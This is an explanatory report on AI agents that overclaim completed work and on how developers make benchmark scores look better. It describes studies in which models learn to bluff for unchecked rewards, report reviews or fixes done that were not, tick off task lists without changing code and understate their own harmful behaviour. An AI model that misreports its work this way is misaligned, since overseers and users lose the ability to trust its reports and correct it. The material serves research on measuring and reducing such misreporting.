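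Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the mechanism directly. In one of their experiments, a small model sees a program and has to decide whether it contains a bug. If it answers "correct", it gets a reward *b* and nobody checks. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input that makes the program fail, and it gets a reward *r* only if the input works. On a buggy program, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always pays *b*. Looking for the bug pays *r* with probability *p*, the model's success rate, or *p* × *r* on average. To a first approximation, training should favour honesty when

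*p* × *r* > *b*.

If the model finds a working input 70% of the time and *b* is 1, *r* has to be more than about 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7). At *r* = 1, bluffing has a higher expected reward, even though the model could find most of the bugs.

The rule held up well across seven set-ups with code, logic puzzles and school maths. No run that started above the threshold ended with honesty at 20% or less. Most runs that started well below it did, but a few that started just below it recovered because training raised the model's success rate in time. In one of the logic set-ups, Bottman and Oblomkov could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity after it had stopped giving that answer, so it had not simply lost the ability to identify it. Rewarding the models too heavily for finding bugs also backfired. When *p* × *r* was three times *b*, they labelled about half of the correct programs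 as buggy.

These experiments show that an unchecked reward is enough to teach a model to bluff. But the models were small, Bottman and Oblomkov chose the rewards to encourage bluffing, and a one-word verdict is much simpler than a status report. The experiments do not show that the models in OverclaimBench learned to bluff in the same way.

OpenAI has tried to correct the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The training may have been too narrow to carry over to file reviews, or there may be another cause.

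### Habits from easier tasks, and plain mistakes

In the other explanation from Smyth and colleagues, the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work and then reported it done. Doing the work and reporting it done would have earned the same rewards, so the model could have learned either one without ever fooling a grader. The difference would appear only later, on a long and tedious task where reporting the work done takes much less effort than doing it.

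No experiment on overclaiming directly supports this explanation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents cheat most on its hardest tasks. That is consistent with the explanation, but a flawed grader could produce the same pattern. The AppWorld results show a different pattern, with false success making up 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. These are shares of failures, so they do not show how often agents made false claims overall.

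Some overclaims may be mistakes. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, it sometimes restated the step correctly without noticing the change and certified that it had checked every line. It may have recognised a familiar argument and reported on the usual version instead of the one it was given. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. Their measure accounts for part of this pattern, though, because when an agent carries out every planned step in order, its report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log of the work.

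If agents were just careless, they should sometimes report failure when they had succeeded. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, offers a small check. Its records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. Carelessness alone does not easily explain mistakes that nearly always favor the agent, but both training-based explanations do. To tell those two apart, someone would need to search the training records for false claims of completion that earned a reward, and only the developers have those records.

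## Would a fixed status report make agents' accounts more accurate?

A fixed status report would include facts that agents often leave out, such as how many of the assigned files they opened. It would probably make accounts more accurate where software fills in the figures from the log. The evidence is less encouraging for fields the agent fills in itself, because agents often write that nothing is missing when something is. Nobody appears to have compared a complete fixed report with free text on the same work, but several experiments from 2026 tested parts of the idea.

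### One run, reported in two ways

Suppose a developer asks an agent to review the 40 files of an online shop's checkout code, replace an outdated function wherever it appears, and run the shop's 60 tests. The agent stops early and writes:

> I reviewed the checkout code and ran tests, 93% of which passed. I searched for the outdated function, found 20 uses, and replaced them all. Pages should load about 30% faster, and the new code should work with the payment company's system.

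No sentence in this summary is plainly false. The table shows the same run on a fixed form.

| Field | Entry | Who can fill it in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files | 40 assigned, 27 opened, 18 fully read | Harness |
| Tests | 60 assigned, 44 run, 41 passed, 3 failed, 16 skipped | Harness |
| Search results | 20 shown out of 70 | Harness, if the search tool gives the total |
| Estimates | Pages load 30% faster (not measured) | Agent |
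| Claims not checked | New code works with the payment company's system | Agent |

The 93% is 41 of the 44 tests the agent ran, but those 41 are only 68% of the 60 it was supposed to run. It never opened 13 files and read only part of another nine. The outdated function may still be in the 50 places that the search matched but did not display. The developer could not have worked out any of this from the summary.

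The number of files assigned must come from the developer's request or from a list the harness makes before the agent starts. If the agent could set that number at the end, it could truthfully report "27 of 27 selected files", much as food companies once chose their own serving sizes.

### Fields the harness can compute

The harness can count files and tests from its own log without relying on the agent's account. Smyth and colleagues used such logs in OverclaimBench and also measured how many of the files' unique lines each agent saw. Agents saw at least part of every file in about a third of runs, but saw every unique line in only 19.3%.

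An agent could inflate the number of files opened by printing one line of each, so the example form has a separate figure for files fully read. Even that figure shows only that the text reached the model, which may still have overlooked a mistake in it.

A log can have gaps too. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that records which files each step read and changed. It limits the size of this record, for example by storing at most 200 links between a step and the files involved, but it reports how many extra links it dropped. A status form needs the same rule, because otherwise "27 files opened" might mean that the harness stopped counting at 27.

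An agent's own opinion is a poor basis for deciding whether its task is finished. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proposes that the harness should decide this, using a check the agent cannot edit. Someone would still have to measure how often the check accepts unfinished work.

### Fields the agent has to judge

Logs don't record whether a figure is a guess or which claims still need checking, so the model has to judge this itself. There is some evidence that models describe themselves inaccurately. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with their behaviour (0.04, where 1 would be perfect).

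The models also erred in their own favour, underestimating their rates of harmful behaviour by 19 percentage points on average. When Blandfort and Pawar asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the answers were about 15 points higher, so most of the understatement seems to come from asking models about themselves.

These were predictions about tendencies, whereas an agent writing a status report can look up what it has just done. But the researchers also gave models a record of their own measured behaviour in other situations, and an outside model with the same record predicted their behaviour better (0.28 against 0.19). The useful information was in the record, and the models had no special insight to add. This suggests letting a second model with access to the log fill in the judged fields, or at least check them.

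### "Found 20" and "first 20 of 4772"

An agent can't report what share of the search results it has seen unless it knows the total. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. When a user asked for documents from 1920, the search tool fetched 20 and returned the message "Found 20 document(s)". The archive had 4,772 documents from that year. An agent filling in the example form would have written "20 shown out of 20" in good faith.

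Jeffries tested how much this kind of wording matters. He wrote two versions of each of 40 tool results, one that left out an important fact and one that stated it. For the 1920 search, the version that stated the fact began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered a question from each version five times, for a total of 1,200 runs.

Two models graded the answers against lists of forbidden claims that Jeffries had written in advance, and a person settled their disagreements. Jeffries forbade claims that the archive contradicted or that the evidence could not support. This rule is broader than OverclaimBench's definition of an overclaim, because an agent that has seen only "Found 20" has nothing in its record to contradict a total of 20. The table covers 32 of the 40 cases because Jeffries used the other eight to refine the grading.

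| Fact missing from the original wording | Overclaims with original wording | Overclaims with clear wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope: the tool searched only part of a long document | 100% | 8% |
| Completeness: there were more results than the tool listed | 62% | 0% |
| Uncertainty: a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Source of an identifier: a number referred to a document, not a scanned page | 100% | 94% |

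The completeness errors started lower because the grading rules allowed an agent to say "the search returned 20", as long as it did not give 20 as the archive's total. Some of the remaining errors about uncertainty involved numbers calculated from estimates. The clear wording marked "page 8 of 14" as an estimate, but it also gave a page number in the wider archive that the tool had calculated from the same estimate. Agents sometimes treated that second number as certain. A form that marks estimates therefore also has to mark any number calculated from them.

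Clear wording barely helped with identifiers. The user wanted a scan's number, but the tool's output contained only a document's number. The clear version labelled it as a document number, as in "[doc:1064]", but agents still usually presented it as a scan number. Only 7 of 120 answers correctly said that the output contained no scan number. Agents may make the same mistake on any form with compulsory fields, entering a wrong value when they do not have the right one. A form should allow "unknown" as an entry, and software should reject a document number in a field meant for scans.

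### Why a second model did not catch the errors

Developers often use another model to verify an agent's answer. Jeffries gave three verifier models a false answer to each question, such as the claim that the archive had exactly 20 documents from 1920, along with one version of the tool's output. On questions about scope, completeness and uncertainty, the verifiers accepted the false answer in all 90 trials with the original wording and in none of 90 with the clear wording. On questions about identifiers, acceptance fell only from 18 of 30 trials to 14 of 30.

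The verifiers had to decide whether the tool's output supported the answer, and "Found 20" does appear to support a total of 20, so they were not being careless. As a control, Jeffries took 46 false answers that agents had written and varied the question and the evidence. Each cell shows how many of 92 verdicts accepted the false answer.

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
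| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the answer supported? | 88 (96%) | 56 (61%) |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 (98%) | 0 (0%) |

The verifiers could reject these answers only if they had both the facts and a question that made the facts relevant. Only asking them to be stricter would have achieved nothing.

The main weakness of the experiment is that some of the clear versions also contained instructions. The one for long documents included the instruction "do NOT tell the user it is absent from the transcript", while the original wording encouraged the mistake with the line "You may tell the user the term does not appear" in the transcript. The drop from 100% to 8% therefore reflects a change of instructions as well as a change of facts. The agents also had to answer from a single tool result, though in normal use they could have searched again. The cases came from faults that Jeffries already knew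 about, so the rates do not show how common such errors are.

Even so, the remedy is easy enough to be worth trying. Jeffries wrote a short prompt to have a coding agent compare what each tool does with what it prints. This check found twelve more faults in the archive's software, and others in OpenClaw and Hermes, two popular open-source agent systems. OpenClaw's maintainers have already accepted a correction.

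### Asking agents to disclose gaps

OverclaimBench is strong evidence against replacing the form with a question about what the agent left out. Its prompts asked agents how they had scoped their reviews, and most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

Models' unprompted disclosures vary widely. *MExAS* (2026), a test of exhaustive document searches, checked whether agents' final messages acknowledged that a search might be incomplete. OpenAI's Codex acknowledged this in 16 of 200 runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 72 of 100. In one of its more candid messages, Codex reported that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed", or about 4%. A compulsory field would require a figure like this in every report.

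The closest test of such a field had a disappointing result. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave 100 invented logs to GPT-5.6 Sol. In each log, an agent had made a narrow database query and then a broader one. The broader query was needed to answer the user's question but never returned any data. The model had to write the agent's answer. In some conditions it also had to fill in a form, either a short one that listed only findings or a longer one with a section for unresolved items.

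| Request added to the log | Answers that mentioned the missing data | Forms that mentioned it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27 of 100 | No form |
| "Be honest in your response." | 91 of 100 | No form |
| Form with findings only | 22 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Form with a section for unresolved items | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

The section for unresolved items changed the forms, and an earlier run with the same logs gave almost the same result (29 against 5). Thirty forms mentioned the missing data, but in the other 70 the model wrote that nothing was unresolved. The forms also gave the reader no new information, because the answers accompanying those 30 forms all mentioned the missing data too.

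A five-word request for honesty improved the answers far more than the form did. But most answers given after that request still used the old data and added a caveat, so they were only partly better. Rocchia draws no firm conclusion about the answers because the model that graded them was unreliable at distinguishing a caveat from a clear statement that the question could not be answered. It was much more reliable at detecting whether an answer mentioned the gap at all, which is the measure shown in the table.

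A more specific field, such as "tool calls that returned no data", might work much better. Before the experiment, Rocchia had asked the same model directly whether any tool call in each log had missing or unreturned data, and it answered yes all 110 times. The model could identify the problem when asked about it specifically, but usually didn't report it under a general heading for unresolved items. The harness could also fill in the specific field by looking for calls without a result, so the report would not depend on the model disclosing them.

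The test covered one model in one scenario, and Rocchia both designed the longer form and checked the grading. The longer form also had about nine times as much text as the short one, so its section for unresolved items may not explain the whole difference in results.

### Boxes ticked out of habit

A box on a form gives readers little information if it nearly always gets the same answer. Two of the agent designs in Advani's data, for example, wrote "success" every time they finished. In Rocchia's experiment, the false statements that nothing was unresolved followed the form's rules. In the earlier run, 69 of 71 also passed the automatic checks in the software for which Rocchia had designed the form.

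Agents can treat a list of tasks in the same way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that resumed a job whose task list was nearly complete, although no code had been changed. The agent ticked off the remaining steps and declared the job finished without changing anything. Someone who read only the list, and not the files, would have thought the work was done.

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) compares claims of completion with the evidence for them in a small test about approving a new supplier. A model first reviewed its plan against a checklist that told it to name evidence someone could check. It then received six claims that steps were complete and accepted them all, though one lacked the required evidence. Software that checked the evidence left that step open. The test had only three runs with one small model, and Salas left the evidence out deliberately,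 so the results show how this failure can happen but not how often it does.

Strict checks can also reject valid submissions. In another of Salas's tests, software rejected any set of documents that lacked a required type. When Salas tried this rule on documents prepared separately from it, the software rejected every incomplete set but also every complete one. A status form with badly chosen requirements could likewise reject honest reports until agents or their developers learned to enter whatever the software accepts.

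### True entries, and facts with no field

A correct entry computed by the harness can still mislead. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair a "flush" command, which sends waiting text to its destination immediately. The agent made the program flush whenever it wrote text, but left the command itself broken. The test checked only whether a flush had happened at some point, so it passed, and a harness would correctly have recorded "1 passed".

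Gao also had two models read the records of software checks and report the results. All 122 verdicts they gave were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts and 11 others claimed more than the evidence covered. A reader who saw only a "passed" field would have got the right verdict but missed these errors, which matter to anyone who relies on the rest of the report.

The example form lacks a field for which version of the code the agent tested. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported a new version of a service as "deployed and healthy" although the health check had run on the old one. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program worked on both practice cases, but the final file differed from every version the model had run. A harness could catch this by recording whether any file changed after the last test.

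Yang and colleagues suggest that a claim of completion should state the version it refers to, how the agent checked it, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. They have not tested whether such reports would change readers' decisions.

Other facts are too specific for any standard list. The agent in the previous section knew that a password change could cause server errors. It could have filled in every line of the example form without mentioning that risk. The form needs a space for anything else the developer should know, but in that space the agent is back to writing free text.

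People have the same difficulty with forms. *Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting* (2026) compared reports that the same participants made through a form and through a chatbot that asked questions. The chatbot reports contained 84% of the relevant details on average, compared with 75% for the form reports. Asking for details helped, but one participant left out a confirmation code they had because nobody had asked for it.

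### Linking claims to the log

Another approach is to let agents write freely and connect each claim to evidence. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that runs alongside an agent and copies its messages, commands and results. A second model groups these records into steps and adds links, such as from a test to the file it checked or from a table to the conclusion it supports. A reviewer can follow the links from a claim in the final report back to the original output.

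The links are less reliable than the copied records because the second model infers what supports what. Kim and colleagues keep the links and records separate so that a reviewer can check the links for mistakes. They demonstrate the system on a data analysis and a coding task but do not measure whether it helps reviewers catch more errors.

A simpler method is to have software issue a receipt each time the agent uses a tool. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which each receipt lists the tool, the time and the number of results, and carries a digital signature that the model cannot forge. If an agent reports finding five emails and the receipt shows three, the software flags the claim. Basu tested the system by planting errors in 1,200 responses. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts, and raised false alarms on 4% of responses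 that had no errors.

The system did less well when an agent presented an inference as a fact (82.3%), partly because it relies on the model to label its own inferences. Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones. A receipt is also only as reliable as the tool that issues it, so if the archive's search tool had issued a receipt for 20 results, "Found 20" would have passed the check.

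Some claims are too vague to check until someone rewrites them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) narrows the statement "A person approves every external email" to emails with attachments that one agent sent outside the organisation in March. The reviewer has to settle this wording before looking at any records, so they can't adjust the claim to fit what they find. A single unapproved email then contradicts the claim, and if the records are incomplete, the answer may be "undecidable".

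These methods are better at catching false claims than selective framing. The claim "93% of tests passed" would link to a log entry showing 41 passes out of 44, but no link would lead to the 16 tests the agent skipped. *NumTrace* (2026), a method for checking financial reports, comes closer to solving this. It records each number's source, unit, and scope, and whether the agent copied or calculated it. A similar record for the 93% would show that it covered only the tests the agent ran, but a reader would still need the form to learn that there were 60 tests in total.

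### An experiment that would settle it

Jeffries changed what agents read, and Rocchia added a form with one general section for gaps. A direct test would compare complete forms with free text, and it would have to keep the work the same so that the reports were the only difference. Researchers could let an agent finish a task, save its state just before it writes the report, and continue from that point several times with different requests:

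- a free-text report;
- a free-text report with "Be honest in your response" added to the request;
- the full form, with the agent filling in every field;
- the full form, with the harness filling in the counts and the agent filling in the rest.

The researchers would compare each report with the log and count false statements and undisclosed gaps separately. They would also need runs in which the agent had done everything, to check whether a form leads agents to report problems that don't exist. Rocchia included such a check and found no false reports of missing data.

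Accurate reports are useful only if people notice what is in them. The researchers should therefore randomly assign the reports to developers and ask whether they would accept the work, send it back or inspect it first. Some developers might overlook "27 opened", just as shoppers overlook a serving size. Others might trust a report too much because its format is tidy.

The experiment would not need to be very large. If free-text reports were misleading in 80% of incomplete runs and a form reduced that to 60%, about 80 incomplete runs per version would usually be enough to detect the difference, assuming the runs were independent. OverclaimBench had 774 incomplete runs, but from only five tasks. Adding tasks would be more useful than repeating the same ones, because agents' behaviour varied so much between tasks.

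A separate trial would have to tell some agents about the form before they start. An agent that knows the harness will count unopened files might read more files, or might just print a line from each. The planted defects in OverclaimBench offer a way to tell which happened, since an agent that actually reads more should also find more defects.

Comparing the two versions of the form may be most useful. If they were equally accurate, developers could add the form to a prompt today. If only the version with computed counts worked, developers would have to change the harness, and the agent's own account of its coverage would add little.

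## How can developers make an evaluation result look better without falsifying it?

A developer can run a test properly, report the score truthfully and still control most of what makes the score look good. Most scores come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The developer decides how many attempts the model gets, which tasks count, how much computing the model can use and what software harness it runs in. It also chooses which results to publish and which rival models to compare them with. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, warns that these choices make it hard to compare any two scores.

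### Attempts

Suppose a model solves a certain task 30% of the time. It fails five independent attempts in a row with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so it succeeds at least once 83% of the time. For a success rate *p* and *k* attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Both 30% and 83% are accurate. The 83% figure is useful if the user can recognise a correct answer, for example by running the code against a set of tests. If nobody can tell which of the five answers is right, the user should expect a success rate closer to 30%.

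The formula works for one task, but not for the average score on a whole benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, gives results for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol's chance of success had been 55.9% on every task, four attempts would have raised its score to 96%. It gained far less because it almost never solved some of the tasks. Readers can't work out a one-attempt score from a four-attempt score, so the developer has to report both, as OpenAI did here.

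### Excluded tasks and refusals

A model that solves 120 of the 200 tasks in a benchmark scores 60%. If the developer leaves out 50 tasks on which the model ran out of time, the score rises to 80%, because the same 120 successes are now counted out of 150. Some exclusions are reasonable, since a broken task doesn't measure the model's ability. But models tend to run out of time on hard tasks, so leaving those out raises the score.

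Developers can also choose whether to count refusals as wrong answers. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and marked refusals as wrong on tests with objectively correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Suppose it got 267 of the other 334 right. It would score 80% on the questions it answered but only 27% on all 1,000. A developer could report the 80% to show that the model was knowledgeable or the 27% to show that it was safe.

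### Sampling error

Luck also affects any score on a limited number of tasks. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way on 500 tasks and about 11 points on 50 tasks. When two models are tested on the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison can usually detect a smaller difference, but readers rarely get the data needed to make one.

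OpenAI's announcement gives scores without margins of error. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Astra scored 74.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8%. On a 500-task test, that lead would amount to one or two tasks. OpenAI also built a test from 20 recent software vulnerabilities, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. With only 20 vulnerabilities, the margin of error on Astra's score could be as wide as 21 points. Astra's lead is too big to be luck, but its size is very uncertain. Readers can work this out only because OpenAI disclosed the number of vulnerabilities.

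A developer who runs a test several times and keeps the best result biases the score upward. OpenAI notes under its tables that scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. Suppose six effort settings are equally good, and each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the six will be about 1.3 points too high on average. That is small for one benchmark, but the bias is upward on every benchmark.

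### One model, 62.7% or 99.9%

The harness can affect a score much more than luck does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and its scores compare the number of moves a model needs with the number people need. The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after each move and drops the oldest messages once the history passes 175,000 characters.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. Sol also produced only a sixth as much text. The comparison was fair because OpenAI used the same model and games and published both scores.

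OpenAI was less careful in its September launch announcement. The table listed scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run in OpenAI's harness with two settings changed, but did not disclose that Sol had run in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out the mismatch and admitted that TNW had repeated the comparison in its launch coverage.

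ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, had tested Astra both ways and published the results on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table shows Astra's score and the total cost of each run, to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's settings | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
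| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

In the standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol (62.7% against 7.8%), but OpenAI's table made it look like thirteen times. If OpenAI's settings had also tripled Sol's score on the non-public games, Sol would have scored about 23%, still far behind Astra. The mixed comparison therefore exaggerated a real improvement.

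### Budgets, limits and prompts

A developer can also raise a score by spending more on computing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, mentions an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on an ARC-AGI benchmark. Such a score can be accurate but of very little use to a customer with a small budget. Readers need the price as well as the effort setting, because the setting doesn't reliably indicate the cost. In the ARC Prize results, Astra's cheapest run in each harness was at maximum effort.

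Limits on time and turns can help or hurt a model's results. The test with 20 vulnerabilities stopped each run after 300 turns, and OpenAI called Sol's score of 5.5% an artifact of that limit. OpenAI put that score in the table and reported in a footnote that Sol scored 11.5% with fewer limits. Astra's 39.0% is about seven times Sol's lower score but 3.4 times the higher one.

Other footnotes describe differences in the instructions or in the test itself. For FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra extra advice, such as to avoid creating needless test files. It based the advice on the instructions in Codex, its coding product, and said it had not tuned them for the test. It did not say whether the other models got the same advice. On BenchCAD, the Claude scores come from a version of the test with three modifications that Anthropic described. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a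 computer, OpenAI used the official tasks and grading instead of Anthropic's modified ones, and included only the tasks that work offline. Someone who reads the tables without the footnotes would assume that every model in a row took the same test under the same conditions.

### The blank cells

As of 5 September, the announcement's tables had 40 rows of results, with columns for Astra, Sol and four models from other companies (three Claude models and Gemini 3.8 Flash). By my count, 89 of the 160 cells for other companies' models were blank, and 13 rows had no score for any of them. In the other 27 rows, Astra was ahead of every rival shown in 21, tied for first in one and behind in five.

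OpenAI deserves some credit for printing those five. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, on which Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 65.0%. There can also be good reasons for leaving out a score. OpenAI omitted the two Fable models from three science benchmarks because they refused most of the questions, though it did not explain why Claude Opus 5 was missing from the same rows. For two other benchmarks, it took Fable's scores from a version with fewer safeguards, which probably made them higher.

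The blanks matter most for OpenAI's broadest claim, that Astra is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Only one of the six alignment rows includes a score for another company's model. The others compare Astra only with Sol or give no comparison. The claim about intelligence is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own table, where Fable 5.1 leads by 4.5 points on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to TNW, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also beat Astra on that index, but the announcement has no column for it.

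*Fortune* compared saved copies of the page and found five results that had changed after publication, according to TNW. Astra's rate on an internal test for false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark went up, so not every change favoured OpenAI. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs. That may well be true, and it would be a good reason to print the margin of error beside each score.

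### Choosing which benchmarks to show

Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and each scores higher on ten. Either developer can make its model look better by publishing only the ten results where it scored higher, without changing any scores. Readers can detect this only if developers report the same benchmarks.

Developers mostly don't report the same benchmarks, according to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026). The study covers the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025, which mentioned 231 benchmarks in all. Of these, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The most popular, a set of competition maths problems called AIME 2025, appeared in just under half of the announcements analysed, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in only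 16%.

This doesn't prove that developers were hiding bad results, because Baack and colleagues could not see which tests a company had run but not reported. Different kinds of model need different tests, and 28% of the benchmarks had come out that same year, so other developers had little time to adopt them. Whatever the reason, readers cannot compare companies on a benchmark that only one of them reports. Developers had also written or co-written 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores.

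Developers can present the same benchmark as a test of different abilities. LiveCodeBench is a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or the ability to act as an agent. A developer with one good coding result can therefore present it as evidence of a broader ability.

None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety or bias. Baack and colleagues note that developers usually put such results in model cards, which their study did not cover. Desai and colleagues checked which of the benchmarks in their study developers had reported for 11 major releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Three releases included a bias benchmark from that list: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. All three reported accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and for two of them it was the only bias result.

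In one question from the bias benchmark BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, rankings on BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests. A developer could therefore make a model better at reasoning and truthfully report a higher score on a bias benchmark, even if the model was no less biased. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers report it less often than accuracy.

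Developers have more room to choose flattering results on safety than on ability. Desai and colleagues found that models that did well on one test of reasoning or knowledge usually did well on others. Tests of bias or of refusing harmful requests often ranked the models quite differently, so a developer that runs several has a good chance of finding one on which its model scores well. Desai and colleagues caution that these tests may disagree because safety has many sides rather than because the tests are bad.

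### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Developers can also choose among versions of a model. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. A statistical method converts the votes into scores like chess ratings, in which a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some companies had tested many versions in private and published a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it launched Llama 4. Several of the paper's researchers, including the leads, worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

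If each score contains some luck, the highest of several will tend to be too high. Singh and colleagues simulated this gain but report inconsistent results, about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 points from testing 20. In a small real test, they also submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

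In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. It objected that the simulated gains depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. LMArena estimated that the gain is only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

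LMArena is right about the simulation, but the overlapping margins don't support its case. They show that identical models can score 17 points apart by chance, and a company that can choose which score to keep will keep the higher one. The copies had margins of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. LMArena is also right that this advantage fades once the public starts voting on the released model. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until they had 2,000 new votes.

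That remedy deals with luck, but some of the 27 versions may have been better than others. LMArena regards helping companies find their best model as a benefit, and users do gain if the winner is better in general. But a version chosen because Arena voters like it may be no better at anything else. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena, in its first response on social media, had not addressed companies picking their best score from dozens. Singh and colleagues wanted every private score published permanently, so that readers could see how many versions a company had tried.

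### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons for some of these choices. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products retain it. A harness that deletes the reasoning tests the model in a condition few customers would choose. Any single set of rules will suit some models better than others, so identical conditions are not automatically fair. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 completed every level of ARC-AGI-3 when it ran in a harness built by Nvidia, so the standard harness holds back that model as well as OpenAI's.

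ARC Prize replies that the standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The organisation now publishes both results with clear labels. This seems the best solution, though it costs more because someone has to run every test twice.

Testing with a large budget can also be informative. Solving a hard problem after an extensive search shows that a model can solve it, whereas a failure may only show that the tester gave up too early or used a poor harness. The result is misleading only if readers expect the same performance on an ordinary budget.

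The argument is most persuasive for dangerous abilities. Someone trying to break into a computer system can retry many times and needs to succeed only once. A model that finds a working attack in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of finding at least one in 50 independent attempts. Reporting only the 5% would make the model look much safer than it is. OpenAI ran Astra's main hacking tests without the safeguards that ordinary users face, and removed a six-hour time limit from one test. Those choices raise the score, but they are cautious if the aim is to learn how much damage the model could do.

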